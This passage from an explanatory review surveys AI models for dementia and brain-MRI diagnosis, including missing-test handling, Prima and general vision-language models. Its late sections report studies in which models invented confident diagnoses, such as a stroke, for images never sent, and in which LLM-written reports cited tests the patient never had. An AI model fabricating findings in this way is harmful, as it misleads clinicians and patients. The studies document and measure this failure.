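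Patients whose amyloid is missed may lose the chance of treatment while it can still help. A false positive could lead to unnecessary treatment with a risk of side effects and delay the correct diagnosis, according to the FDA's announcement as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. The balance between these errors also shifts with prevalence. At the clinic in Brescia, Italy, where 71% of patients had Alzheimer's changes, only 84% of negative results were right, even with two cut-offs.

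### Adding a model to a blood test

A model could most obviously help patients whose plasma p-tau217 results are uncertain. In *Predicting PET amyloid positivity in the intermediate plasma p-tau217 group*, Hale, Basche and colleagues (2025) studied 137 such patients, 47 of whom had amyloid. Age alone predicted amyloid with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding APOE ε4 status, body size and a memory score raised it to 0.67, but the increase was not statistically significant.

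A model with an AUROC of 0.67 would help few of the 150 uncertain patients in the example. With the same two cut-offs, it would classify about 30 of them, seven or eight wrongly. The other 120 would still need a scan. Nearly all of Hale and colleagues' participants had no cognitive impairment, and their model didn't use MRI, so a model with more inputs might do better in a memory clinic.

Liang and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on a broader combination of data from 170 people at a Florida research center: blood tests, cognitive scores, APOE status and MRI. The AUROC was 0.89 in internal tests. The ratio of p-tau217 to blood amyloid influenced the predictions most, and MRI measurements contributed much less.

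The model did poorly on 129 people from the latest phase of ADNI, with an AUROC of 0.64. It identified half of the people with amyloid and correctly classified 70% of those without it. Its overall accuracy was 63%, slightly below the 64% it would have reached by calling everyone negative. One reason is that the Florida and ADNI groups had different blood tests. The average p-tau217 level was 0.69 picograms per milliliter in Florida and 0.20 in ADNI. The team rescaled each group's measurements separately because the model otherwise called almost everyone negative. The same failure could occur if a hospital changed its laboratory's test.

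The different blood tests can't be the whole explanation. When Liang and colleagues trained and tested the model within the ADNI group alone, the AUROC was only 0.55. The group was small and two-thirds of its members had normal cognition, but p-tau217 from the same manufacturer reached at least 0.93 alone in patients with symptoms. A combined model can therefore perform worse than the blood test it contains, so anyone evaluating one should compare it with that test alone on the same patients.

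Kwon and colleagues' results look more favorable to combining data. They tried to identify people who had both amyloid and a clinical diagnosis of MCI or probable Alzheimer's disease. The MMSE and p-tau217 together had an AUROC of 0.898, and adding information such as age, APOE status and a questionnaire on daily activities raised it to 0.928. But clinicians had used the MMSE and that questionnaire to verify some of the diagnoses, so incorporation bias may account for part of the gain, as the team acknowledges. The improvement in detecting impairment also doesn't help a doctor who already knows that a patient is impaired and wants to know whether they have amyloid.

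A model can add more when it predicts where tau has accumulated and how much there is. A blood test gives one number for the whole body, while an MRI shows which brain regions have shrunk. *Unlocking Tau PET Accessibility* (Karlsson, Vogel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 1,195 people, found that blood tests combined with MRI best predicted the amount of tau, and that MRI was the most useful input for predicting which side of the brain had more.

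The group's 2026 model produces a complete synthetic tau PET scan using a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a summary and then expands that summary into a new image. The model adds the patient's age and p-tau217 level at the most compressed stage. Direct links between the two halves of the network preserve anatomical detail that compression would lose. The team trained the model on people from 13 cohorts and tested it internally, on 678 other people from the same cohorts.

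For the 318 test participants with a p-tau217 result, the amount of tau in the synthetic scans correlated with the real amount at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the brain region. These correlations were 0.06 to 0.11 higher than those for p-tau217 alone. An expert also made similar judgments from the real and synthetic scans about whether someone had early, late or no visible Alzheimer's tau (kappa 0.69).

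Karlsson and colleagues generated tau scans for 358 people with normal cognition and followed their records for an average of 6.5 years. People with amyloid and early-stage synthetic tau developed dementia at 12 times the rate of people with neither. For those with amyloid and more widespread synthetic tau, the rate was 45 times as high, with a plausible range of 19 to 110. A simpler method, using one cut-off for p-tau217 and another for brain shrinkage, gave rates about 18 and 17 times as high, so it couldn't separate the two stages. Without p-tau217, the network's scans put nobody in the widespread group, and the comparison failed.

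These results are the best evidence that a model can add something to a blood test, but they concern the stage of Alzheimer's disease, and the model was least accurate for patients with other dementias. Its average error in the amount of tau was 21% for those patients, compared with 6% to 15% for the other groups. It greatly overestimated tau in one patient with frontotemporal dementia who also had amyloid, a high p-tau217 level and a shrunken brain. Real tau scans have a related limit. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Approves Imaging Agent for Alzheimer's Patients* (2026) reports that when the FDA approved the tracer Tauklarify in August 2026, it specified that the tracer's effectiveness for tau diseases other than Alzheimer's is not established.

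## Which tests add accuracy, and what happens when one is missing

Adding MRI to a blood test improved Karlsson and colleagues' estimates of tau, but Liang and colleagues' combination of blood tests, MRI and cognitive scores did poorly in a second group of patients. More data therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer. PET is also expensive and many patients decline a spinal tap, so a clinic needs to know how much each test adds and how a model performs when a patient hasn't had one of them.

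### MRI with and without other data

Guarnier, Reinelt and colleagues compared MRI alone with MRI plus other data in *Cascaded Multimodal Deep Learning in the Differential Diagnosis, Progression Prediction, and Staging* (2025). Their system, TelDem, starts from a learned list of 256 numbers and updates it with one kind of data at a time, skipping any kind the patient lacks. The 7,159 participants came from ADNI, a similar Australian study called AIBL, and FTLDNI, a study of frontotemporal disease.

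The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group that the system classifies correctly, averaged across groups. The clinical data were demographics and questionnaires on mood and behavior, plus cognitive scores in every task except staging.

| Task | MRI alone | With clinical data | With spinal fluid, blood and genetic markers too | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Alzheimer's or one of three frontotemporal syndromes | 61.1% | 75.0% | Not tested | 20% |
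| The same, with the frontotemporal syndromes merged | 69.5% | 90.1% | Not tested | 33% |
| Staging: normal, MCI or Alzheimer's | 55.6% | 60.9% | 64.1% | 33% |
| Whether MCI progresses to Alzheimer's | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.8% | 50% |

The largest gain, from 69.5% to 90.1%, came in a task whose inputs included the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating. ADNI uses both to decide who counts as normal and who has Alzheimer's, so incorporation bias probably accounts for part of the gain. Guarnier and colleagues left cognitive scores out of the staging task for this reason, and the clinical data added only five points there.

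As with AIDD, differences between data sources may also have helped, because all the Alzheimer's patients came from ADNI or AIBL and all the frontotemporal patients came from FTLDNI. Healthy volunteers came from all three studies, so coming from FTLDNI was not in itself a sign of illness. But a system that recognized the study could still use it to tell Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia. The team had no external test that could expose such a shortcut.

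According to the abstract, spinal fluid markers played a key role in the system's decisions. That finding comes from the staging task, where the system's internal response was largest for spinal fluid amyloid. Spinal fluid played no part in separating Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, because only ADNI had measured it.

A large internal response also doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. Spinal fluid, blood and genetic markers together added 3.2 points to staging and 1.8 to predicting progression, but the study can't show how much of that came from amyloid. About 81% of the staging data had no spinal fluid result, so the markers may add more for a patient whose results are available.

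Extra data can also make a model worse at one diagnosis. With clinical data added, TelDem detected fewer cases of the nonfluent variant of primary progressive aphasia, a frontotemporal syndrome that first affects speech. It more often misclassified them as the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia.

### When a cognitive score does most of the work

*MEMOIR-VLM* describes a model that classifies people as having normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's disease and also answers questions about them. Its developers tested it on 474 people, using every combination of structural MRI, diffusion MRI and clinical scores and hiding the other inputs each time. Balanced accuracy was 70.0% with clinical scores alone and 70.7% with all the data. A simple classifier using only clinical scores did as well as the model with diffusion scans, so the developers don't claim that imaging improves diagnosis.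 Imaging clearly helped with only one task, estimating a person's age.

Incorporation bias probably explains much of this, because doctors decide who has normal cognition, MCI or dementia largely from scores like these. Scans are more useful for identifying which disease causes the impairment, but none of the experiments in the rest of this section test that.

Scans add more when developers leave out cognitive scores. Nguyen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities*, left them out because they would reveal the diagnosis. Adding MRI to clinical records, genetic data and spinal fluid markers raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.3%. Adding the genetic and spinal fluid data to clinical records and MRI raised it by only 0.3 points. Spinal fluid results were available for 24% of visits, so for most visits this category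 held only the APOE gene.

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts*, removed one modality at a time and retrained their model, MREF-AD, on 1,530 ADNI participants. The model did not use cognitive scores. Its F1 score was 0.66 with all modalities, 0.64 without demographics, 0.61 without MRI and 0.60 without amyloid PET.

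*TriFusion-ADFormer* reports the opposite of the MEMOIR-VLM result. MRI alone sorted people into the same three groups with 82.3% accuracy, cognitive scores alone with 76.5%, and MRI, scores and text together with 86.0%. The MRI figure needs checking before anyone relies on it, because Guarnier, Nguyen and Zhuang's teams all got between 55% and 58% from MRI alone on the same kind of task.

How much a scan helps also depends on the patient. In *AT-Attn* (2026), which followed people over several visits, MRI helped most clearly for those who already had dementia at their first included visit. Brain shrinkage is usually more visible by that stage.

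### What a missing test gives away

A missing test can be a clue to what a doctor suspected, as the use of contrast agent could be in the Paris scans. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, studied how it affects dementia prediction among about 500,000 British volunteers in UK Biobank.

A model can still use the fact that nobody ordered a test, even after a developer fills in the average for the missing result. Suppose the average level of amyloid in spinal fluid is 843 units, and the developer enters 843 for every patient without a result. Hundreds of patients now share exactly that value, and a decision tree can pick them out with one cut-off just below 843 and another just above it.

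Kavaklı and Tek instead replaced each missing value with that of a randomly chosen participant, so that a model couldn't tell which values had been missing. They tested this on an existing dementia model that normally handles gaps itself. Its average precision, a version of AUPR, was 0.127 with information about which values were missing and 0.118 without it, compared with about 0.023 for guessing. AUROC fell only from 0.847 to 0.841. These differences are small, but UK Biobank gave its volunteers a planned assessment. The effect could be much larger in a hospital, where doctors order spinal taps based on what they suspect.

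The pattern of which tests were ordered can improve a model's predictions at the same hospital, because a specialist's decision to order a test reflects knowledge of the patient. But, like the contrast cue, the pattern may mislead the model at another hospital. It may also mislead the model about a new patient for whom nobody has ordered tests yet, because the model may treat the missing tests as a sign that no doctor is worried.

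Random replacement can give an 85-year-old with severe memory loss the blood results of a healthy 50-year-old. Guarnier and colleagues instead hid real results during training until each diagnosis had the same share missing. If 30% of people with MCI and 10% of people with Alzheimer's had spinal fluid results, this method would hide two-thirds of the MCI results. If only one group had the test, it would hide all of that group's results, and the model would learn nothing from the test.

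### From filled-in averages to distillation

Filling in a typical value is the simplest way to handle a missing test, but it can fail badly if the model was trained only on complete records. Zhuang and colleagues trained several models on complete data, then removed either the PET or the MRI measurements from the test patients. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had an F1 score of 0.63 with complete data and about 0.20 with one scan missing, roughly the same as always answering "normal."

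A developer can instead estimate the missing test from the others. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-PoE*, do this with a short list of numbers that represents the scan, which is easier than generating a whole image. Each test, real or estimated, then contributes a value and a variance, a measure of its uncertainty. The model combines them as follows:

combined value = sum of (value ÷ variance) ÷ [1 + sum of (1 ÷ variance)]

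Suppose a real MRI contributes 2 with a variance of 1, and an estimated PET scan contributes −2 with a variance of 4. The combined value is (2 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.67. If the model treated the two as equally certain, the combined value would be 0. The method works only if the model learns to give estimated scans larger variances than real ones.

Yang and colleagues trained their model on ADNI records, including those with missing tests. They then tested it on 471 people with complete records, hiding some tests to create each combination of available tests. The clinical data included the MMSE and other cognitive scores. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of ShaSpec, an earlier method that also fills in missing data.

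| Data available | PRA-PoE | ShaSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| Clinical data and MRI | 68.7% | 56.3% |
| Clinical data and FDG-PET | 70.1% | 59.9% |
| Clinical data and amyloid PET | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| All four | 72.1% | 60.7% |

Adding the three scans raised PRA-PoE's score by about seven points and lowered ShaSpec's by about seven, so a clinic using ShaSpec would have got better results without them. No data were missing in the last row, so poor estimates of missing data can't explain ShaSpec's loss there.

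Masking makes the model ignore missing data instead of filling in invented values. The Boston University model was trained with features hidden at random to prepare it for such gaps, but its AUROC still fell to 0.68 on the sparse Framingham records.

MREF-AD applies masking to a mixture of experts, a set of small networks whose answers another network weights for each patient. Of its 29 experts, 14 each cover one brain region on MRI, 14 cover the same regions on amyloid PET, and one covers demographics. If a patient has no PET scan, the 14 PET experts get a weight of zero and the other weights are scaled up to total 1. MREF-AD's F1 score stayed above 0.50 when either scan was missing. A version retrained without PET scored 0.60 and one retrained without MRI scored 0.61, so a hospital that never has one of the scans may be better off with a model trained without it.

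Distillation uses the complete records to train a model for incomplete ones. Nguyen and colleagues' method, GRIP, first compresses each kind of data into 128 numbers. It then trains two "teacher" networks that are used only during training. One receives the correct diagnosis and predicts plausible results for a missing test. The other receives all the patient's real data and gives a probability for each diagnosis, such as 60% MCI and 40% Alzheimer's.

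The "student", the model the clinic uses, receives records with some tests hidden. It draws a random plausible value for each hidden test, and training pushes the range it draws from toward the first teacher's. It then makes a diagnosis and learns from both the true label and the second teacher's graded answer. Because a missing MRI could have looked many different ways, random draws train the student to be less certain when the available tests leave the answer open. Using the single most likely value instead lowered accuracy by less than a point but nearly doubled the error in the student's confidence estimates.

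### Accuracy and calibration for each combination of tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested GRIP against nine other methods on 737 ADNI participants whose data were not used for training. The table compares GRIP with PRA-PoE and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Each pair of figures gives accuracy at distinguishing normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's, followed by calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

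| Data available | GRIP | PRA-PoE | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | 51.5% / 3.9 | 49.8% / 10.1 | 51.5% / 5.6 |
| Genetic and spinal fluid data | 44.4% / 2.7 | 45.9% / 3.6 | 45.6% / 2.7 |
| MRI | 57.5% / 3.9 | 56.8% / 11.1 | 55.6% / 9.2 |
| Clinical, genetic and spinal fluid | 53.7% / 2.7 | 51.0% / 9.9 | 53.6% / 5.0 |
| Clinical and MRI | 61.0% / 3.8 | 59.2% / 10.7 | 59.4% / 8.8 |
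| MRI, genetic and spinal fluid | 58.4% / 3.4 | 57.9% / 11.0 | 56.4% / 9.5 |
| All three kinds | 61.3% / 3.2 | 59.6% / 9.9 | 59.7% / 9.1 |
| Whatever each person really had | 59.6% / 2.8 | 58.0% / 9.3 | 58.7% / 7.3 |

GRIP's accuracy is not significantly higher than XGBoost's. Every method in this comparison trained on records with tests hidden, while the models in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment trained on complete records. That difference in training may explain the drop to 0.20 in their experiment better than the simplicity of the methods does.

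GRIP has a clearer advantage in calibration. Yang and colleagues designed PRA-PoE to avoid overconfidence but published no calibration measure. Here its calibration error averaged 9.5 points over the seven combinations, but a second set of training runs gave 5.1, so the figure is unstable. Zhuang and colleagues didn't measure MREF-AD's calibration either. Flex-MoE, another mixture of experts, had an average calibration error of 13.1 points.

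Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence using separate ADNI patients, with one adjustment for each combination of tests, and every method became well calibrated on ADNI. The correction didn't always work on other cohorts. On AIBL, the calibration error was 4.2 points for both GRIP and XGBoost but 9.4 for PRA-PoE. On OASIS-3, it was 8.7 for GRIP, 7.6 for XGBoost and 14.4 for PRA-PoE.

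A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. GRIP's balanced accuracy was 50.2% on AIBL and 42.0% on OASIS-3, compared with 33% for guessing, and no method did better than 50.5% and 43.5%, respectively. Part of the drop on OASIS-3 may come from its labels, because the team had to derive the MCI group from doctors' written diagnoses.

### Credit for tests the patient never had

A doctor may also want to know which tests a prediction is based on. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examined whether explanations give credit to tests the patient never had, which the paper calls phantom attribution.

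A small transformer predicted which of 307 ADNI participants with MCI and complete data would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months; 91 did. Kamalov hid every combination of MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and APOE results, 15 in all, but always kept demographics and cognitive scores. Kamalov then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the six kinds of data. The table compares five ways to handle the hidden tests. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the probabilities are too extreme.

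| Strategy | What replaces a missing test | AUROC | Calibration slope | Credit given to missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | The average in the training data | 0.881 | 0.96 | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | Twenty estimates from the patient's other data, with the predictions averaged | 0.892 | 0.99 | 22.6% |
| Indicator | The average, plus a flag that the test is missing | 0.897 | 1.00 | 11.7% |
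| Placeholder | A learned vector that stands for "missing" | 0.893 | 0.94 | 13.5% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 0.895 | 0.90 | 13.1% |

The strategies predicted about equally well, and all of them assigned some importance to missing tests. Their share of the total importance rose to between 28% and 45% when all four tests were missing. Amyloid PET, the test that ADNI participants most often lacked, received the largest share.

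Shapley values compare a prediction with a reference, and the choice of reference affects how much phantom attribution they show. Kamalov first used an average patient. Mean imputation then gave missing tests no credit, because the filled-in values were identical to the reference. With real participants as the reference, missing tests received 17.8% of the credit. A developer could therefore report no phantom attribution by combining mean imputation with an average-patient reference, without fixing the problem.

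Multiple imputation estimates a missing PET result partly from the patient's memory scores and age, so the missing scan gets some of the credit that belongs to those measures. For the placeholder and dropout strategies, Kamalov suggests that the models may respond to the fact that a test is missing, which can be informative. That explanation is weaker here because the models were trained on people with complete records, and tests were hidden at random.

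Kamalov then gave the credit scores to three small open-weight language models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The four models wrote 51,200 short reports for doctors about 40 of the participants. When the prompt didn't say which tests were missing, the small models acknowledged a missing test 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. It also cut the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. Each report contains many claims, so this error affected a larger share of reports. A language model that checked a sample found it in 17.5% of the small models' reports.

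According to the paper's abstract, each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that a report cited a missing test. One unit is the full range from 0% to 100% of the credit, so a more realistic rise of ten percentage points would raise the odds by only about 7%. Each additional missing test multiplied the odds by 2.4.

The reports were least reliable about which test to order next. Kamalov checked these statements by restoring the hidden result and seeing whether the predicted risk moved by at least ten percentage points. Without a checking step, the small models were right 27% to 41% of the time, and their errors came mostly from exaggerating the value of the missing test. Claude tended to understate it. Claude was right 17% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the missing tests, 6% when the prompt mentioned them, and 82% when it had to fill in a fixed template.

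Checking each statement against the restored result and sending errors back for revision raised accuracy to 69% for the small models and 99.9% for Claude. A clinic couldn't run that check, because a patient who hasn't had a PET scan has no hidden result to restore. The clinic could instead rerun the model with hypothetical results, as Kamalov suggests, and tell the doctor how much each would change the prediction. But this would only describe the model's behavior, and the test might still be worth ordering for reasons the model doesn't cover, such as deciding on treatment.

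## One model for many neurological diseases: Prima and general-purpose AI

The systems described so far mostly deal with dementia, but a brain scan may also show a tumor, a stroke, an infection or nothing abnormal. Prima, a model from the University of Michigan, takes a complete brain MRI examination and scores 52 such findings at once. Lyu, Harake and colleagues trained it on 221,147 examinations of more than 170,000 people, most of the examinations the university's hospitals had stored since they began keeping scans digitally over two decades earlier (*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, 2025).

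Dementia is not among the 52 diagnoses, because the report summaries used in training don't include patients' clinical diagnoses. To test Prima on dementia, the team trained a small extra classifier on scans from ADNI and OASIS-1. It matched or beat earlier models, but it gave only a yes-or-no answer, so it couldn't tell one cause of dementia from another.

### Learning from scans and reports

An MRI examination usually includes several sequences, which are 3D scans of the same head taken with different settings. Prima cuts each sequence into small blocks and compresses each block to 256 numbers. A transformer then combines the blocks of one sequence with the sequence's name, such as "AX_T2", and a second transformer combines all the sequences into 10,240 numbers that describe the whole examination. Prima accepts any mix of sequences. It also needs no skull-stripping, so traces of that step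 are not a possible shortcut for the model.

Training paired each examination with the radiologist's report on it, so nobody had to label the 221,147 examinations by hand. The model learned to turn each examination into a list of numbers similar to the one for its own report and different from those for other patients' reports. Before training, GPT-3.5 condensed each report to its main findings and removed remarks about normal structures and earlier scans. When the team trained on full reports instead, the model overfitted, matching scans to reports by details of the text that had nothing to do with diagnosis.

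The labels for the 52 diagnoses also came from the reports. Software searched the reports for keywords, and GPT-4 then answered yes or no for each diagnosis. In a check of five diagnoses, GPT-4's answers matched an expert's 94% of the time on average. A small final network learned to predict GPT-4's labels from Prima's 10,240 numbers.

### A year of later examinations

Lyu and colleagues tested Prima on all 29,435 brain MRIs done at their health system from June 2023 through May 2024, and excluded no patients. The journal version (2026) gives the total as 29,431 and reports almost the same mean score.

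| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 52 diagnoses, mean, MRI only | 0.901 |
| 52 diagnoses, mean, MRI and clinical context | 0.921 |
| Lowest: arachnoid cysts (fluid-filled sacs, usually harmless) | 0.783 |
| Highest: high-grade gliomas (fast-growing brain tumors) | 0.997 |
| Which patients to refer to neurosurgery, mean | 0.851 |
| Which patients to refer to neurology, mean | 0.891 |

Including everyone makes this a more realistic test than most in the field, but someone with a brain tumor who had scans in both 2022 and 2023 would appear in both the training and test data. Prima can't memorize 170,000 people as easily as a small network memorizes 200, so this overlap may have only a slight effect on the results. A separate score for new patients would show how large the effect is. The test data also came from the same hospitals as the training data. Prima's sensitivity was similar on public collections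 of tumor and stroke scans from elsewhere, but the team didn't report false alarms on those scans.

The clinical context is the patient's history and the reason for the scan. GPT-4o-mini extracted both from the radiology report, which also supplied the diagnosis. A reason such as "follow up known glioblastoma" practically reveals the diagnosis. But context added only 0.02 to the mean AUROC, so most of the performance comes from the scans. The mean AUROC without context, 0.901, is the safer figure.

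The mean gives each diagnosis equal weight, so it isn't inflated the way the Boston University model's micro-average is. But it is a poor guide to how Prima would perform on a rare diagnosis in practice. Dandy-Walker malformation, a defect in the development of the cerebellum, appears in 335 of the 221,147 training examinations. At the same rate, a test year would include about 45 patients with it. If Prima's AUROC for the malformation equals the mean of 0.92 and the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off with equal sensitivity and specificity would give 84% for each. Prima would then flag 38 of the 45 patients and about 4,700 people without the malformation.

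Like the Boston University model, Prima was trained with extra weight on rare findings, so its scores aren't probabilities. The weight for Dandy-Walker malformation is about 659, so if training fully reached its goal, a score of 0.9 would mean about a 1.3% chance of having the malformation. Lyu and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated, but they compared them with balanced accuracy, which treats people with and without a finding as equally common.

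Fromson wrote in the university's announcement, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI*, that Prima detected neurological conditions with "up to 97.5% accuracy". The preprint instead reports a mean AUROC of 92.0 ± 5.5%, and 92.0 plus 5.5 is exactly 97.5. If the figure came from that sum, it is neither an accuracy nor Prima's best result.

### Why reports teach the radiologist's opinion

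Radiologists' mistakes end up in Prima's labels, just as clinicians' misdiagnoses did in the dementia models' labels. If a radiologist overlooks a small tumor, the report doesn't mention it, GPT-4 labels the examination as tumor-free, and the test counts it as a false alarm if Prima finds the tumor. Prima's scores therefore measure agreement with Michigan's radiologists and can't show whether Prima is better than they are.

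Occasional errors should matter less in training, because thousands of other reports describe similar tumors correctly. Habitual errors are harder to average out. If radiologists often leave harmless arachnoid cysts out of their reports, many scans with cysts will be labeled "no cyst", which is one possible reason for Prima's lowest score. Lyu and colleagues cite research that found expert neuroradiologists to be more than 94% accurate. If 6% of the reports contained an error, about 1,770 test examinations would have a faulty reference standard.

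Radiologists also know why a doctor ordered the scan, and may interpret an ambiguous spot differently in someone with known cancer. Biopsies, operations and later scans could provide a more independent check for patients who have them.

### Triage and fairness

Prima can also sort examinations by urgency so that radiologists read the most serious ones first. The team assigned each diagnosis to a priority level, with bleeding under the skull's lining (subdural hematoma) near the top and arachnoid cysts near the bottom. Prima's priority scores correlated with these levels at 0.69, and it rarely confused normal scans with the most urgent ones. But the levels were derived from the diagnoses in the reports, so this test largely repeats the diagnostic one.

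The average wait for a report at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to more than two days in 2024, and patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely to wait a week. Prima produces its output in under three seconds. Fromson writes that it can automatically alert doctors to strokes and hemorrhages. But the study ran offline and nobody acted on Prima's output, so the study couldn't measure whether any patient got treatment sooner. Currents' *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* contrasts Prima with CT software built for one specific task, a type of tool that researchers have tested in working hospitals.

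To test fairness, Lyu and colleagues compared Prima's sensitivity in each group with its sensitivity in patients from the whole population who had the same diagnoses. They found small gaps across race, sex, age, insurance, region and other factors. Their threshold for a meaningful gap was ten percentage points, which is generous because a model that missed 19 of 100 cases in one group and 10 of 100 in another would pass. The check also relies on radiologists' reports, so if radiologists overlooked more disease in one group, Prima could overlook the same cases without lowering its measured sensitivity.

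The team describes the study as only the first stage of certifying a medical AI, a test of basic competence before any supervised use with patients.

### General-purpose models on brain scans

Vision-language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude take images and text as input and respond in text. Lyu and colleagues tried to include OpenAI's models in their comparison, but the models refused to diagnose MRI scans. Newer models answer such requests, and several groups have tested them on neurological images.

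*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on single MRI and CT images of tumors, strokes, multiple sclerosis, other abnormalities and normal brains. The models named the type of scan and the angle almost perfectly. They identified tumors most reliably, did moderately well on stroke, and did poorly on multiple sclerosis, rare abnormalities and the exact subtype of a disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat had the best overall diagnostic results. Leming and Im's hospital model also did poorly on multiple sclerosis.

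A single image is much simpler than a full examination, which may have hundreds of slices. For *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) wrote 56,953 questions about complete 3D brain MRIs and compared models with two clinicians. The first version of the questions was seriously flawed because a method that never received a scan could answer more than 80% of them. The team removed question types that nearly always had the same answer, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, spread the correct choice evenly over the four answer positions, and deleted the names of datasets. Accuracy without the scans then fell to 44.6%, compared with 39.5% for random guessing.

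| Method on the final yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each type of question, no scan | 49.4% |
| Two clinicians, 100 questions | 48.9% on average |
| Best general vision-language model | 47.5% |
| 3D network trained on the questions | 43.7% |

On NeuroQA, the best model did slightly worse with the scans than a method that ignored them. The clinicians' score doesn't mean that they can't read an MRI, because some answers came from software measurements, such as whether a hippocampus was larger than the median, or from clinical scales that a scan can't show. The two clinicians also disagreed on 44 of the 100 questions. NeuroQA is good evidence that the models gained little from these scans, but it doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than doctors at diagnosis.

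Models trained on hospital scans do better. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that one of them, NeuroVFM, beat GPT-5 on diagnosis, written reports and triage. Neuro-VL, the Michigan group's latest model, in turn outperformed NeuroVFM. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), Zhao, Rao and colleagues trained Neuro-VL on 911,506 MRI and CT examinations and connected its image network to a language model so that it can answer questions and write reports. This time the team kept every patient with scans in both periods out of the training data.

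Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL and other AI models on 31,975 questions about scans from Michigan and 24 public collections from 21 countries. Averaged over 17 groups of questions, Neuro-VL's accuracy was 15.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, 16.9 higher than Gemma 4's (Google's open-weight model), and 23.0 higher than NeuroVFM's. Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the way the questions were written, because models from the GPT-5 family wrote both Neuro-VL's training questions and many of the test questions from radiology reports. The study compared only AI models, using radiologists' reports and expert annotations as the reference, so it doesn't show how Neuro-VL compares with a radiologist. A study of clinicians working with Neuro-VL is under way.

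The newest general models have improved at seeing brain scans. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether an MRI and a PET scan were correctly aligned, where guessing scores about 50%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% without examples and 97.1% after one aligned and one misaligned example. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 72.1% to 89.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 51.0% to 72.1%. Judging alignment is far simpler than recognizing a disease, but the wording of the question can't reveal the answer, so a high score has to come from the images. Omarov's review concludes that the benefit of such broad models in neurology still depends, among other things, on how they handle subtle abnormalities.

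### Confident findings from no image

A correct answer about a scan doesn't prove that a model used the scan. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage*, a Stanford study, with 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including brain MRI, chest X-rays, birds and license plates. They sent the questions without the images and didn't tell the models that anything was missing.

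The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average, even though the image was missing. When the team added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. GPT-5 scored the answers and counted any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. A vague but confident reply would therefore count, though the published examples are specific. When asked to check an MRI for signs of a recent stroke, Gemini 3 Pro described a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed a stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery.

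The invented diagnoses also leaned toward disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe a brain MRI and give a diagnosis, in a prompt that falsely said one image was attached. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases together were much more frequent. A hospital system could recreate this situation if an upload failed but the software still listed an attachment. The models' chat apps reported a missing image more often than the direct programming interface did, but adding the same false line about an attachment largely removed that protection.

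Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer that way. The table shows three of the models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-choice medical questions on which guessing would score 20%. The middle column is calculated from the team's counts of correct answers.

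| Model | With images | Without images | With images, after removing questions that any of the three answered blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 52% |

The first two models score about the same with images, but both got most of their correct answers from the text. Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images, so it evidently used them. The last column comes from a procedure called B-Clean, which removed 74% of the questions. That share overstates how many questions can be answered without the images, because three independent random guessers would between them get 49% of the questions right.

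Some of the accuracy without images comes from legitimate medical knowledge, since a patient's age and symptoms narrow the possibilities for a doctor too. Some comes from patterns in how people write test questions. The team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is a reason for caution about any claim that a model outperforms doctors on a benchmark.

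### Separating reading from guessing

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when a model is given an image, its answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image or guessed. The paper's method therefore compares the model's answers with and without the image. Several tests work similarly, each changing one part of the input.

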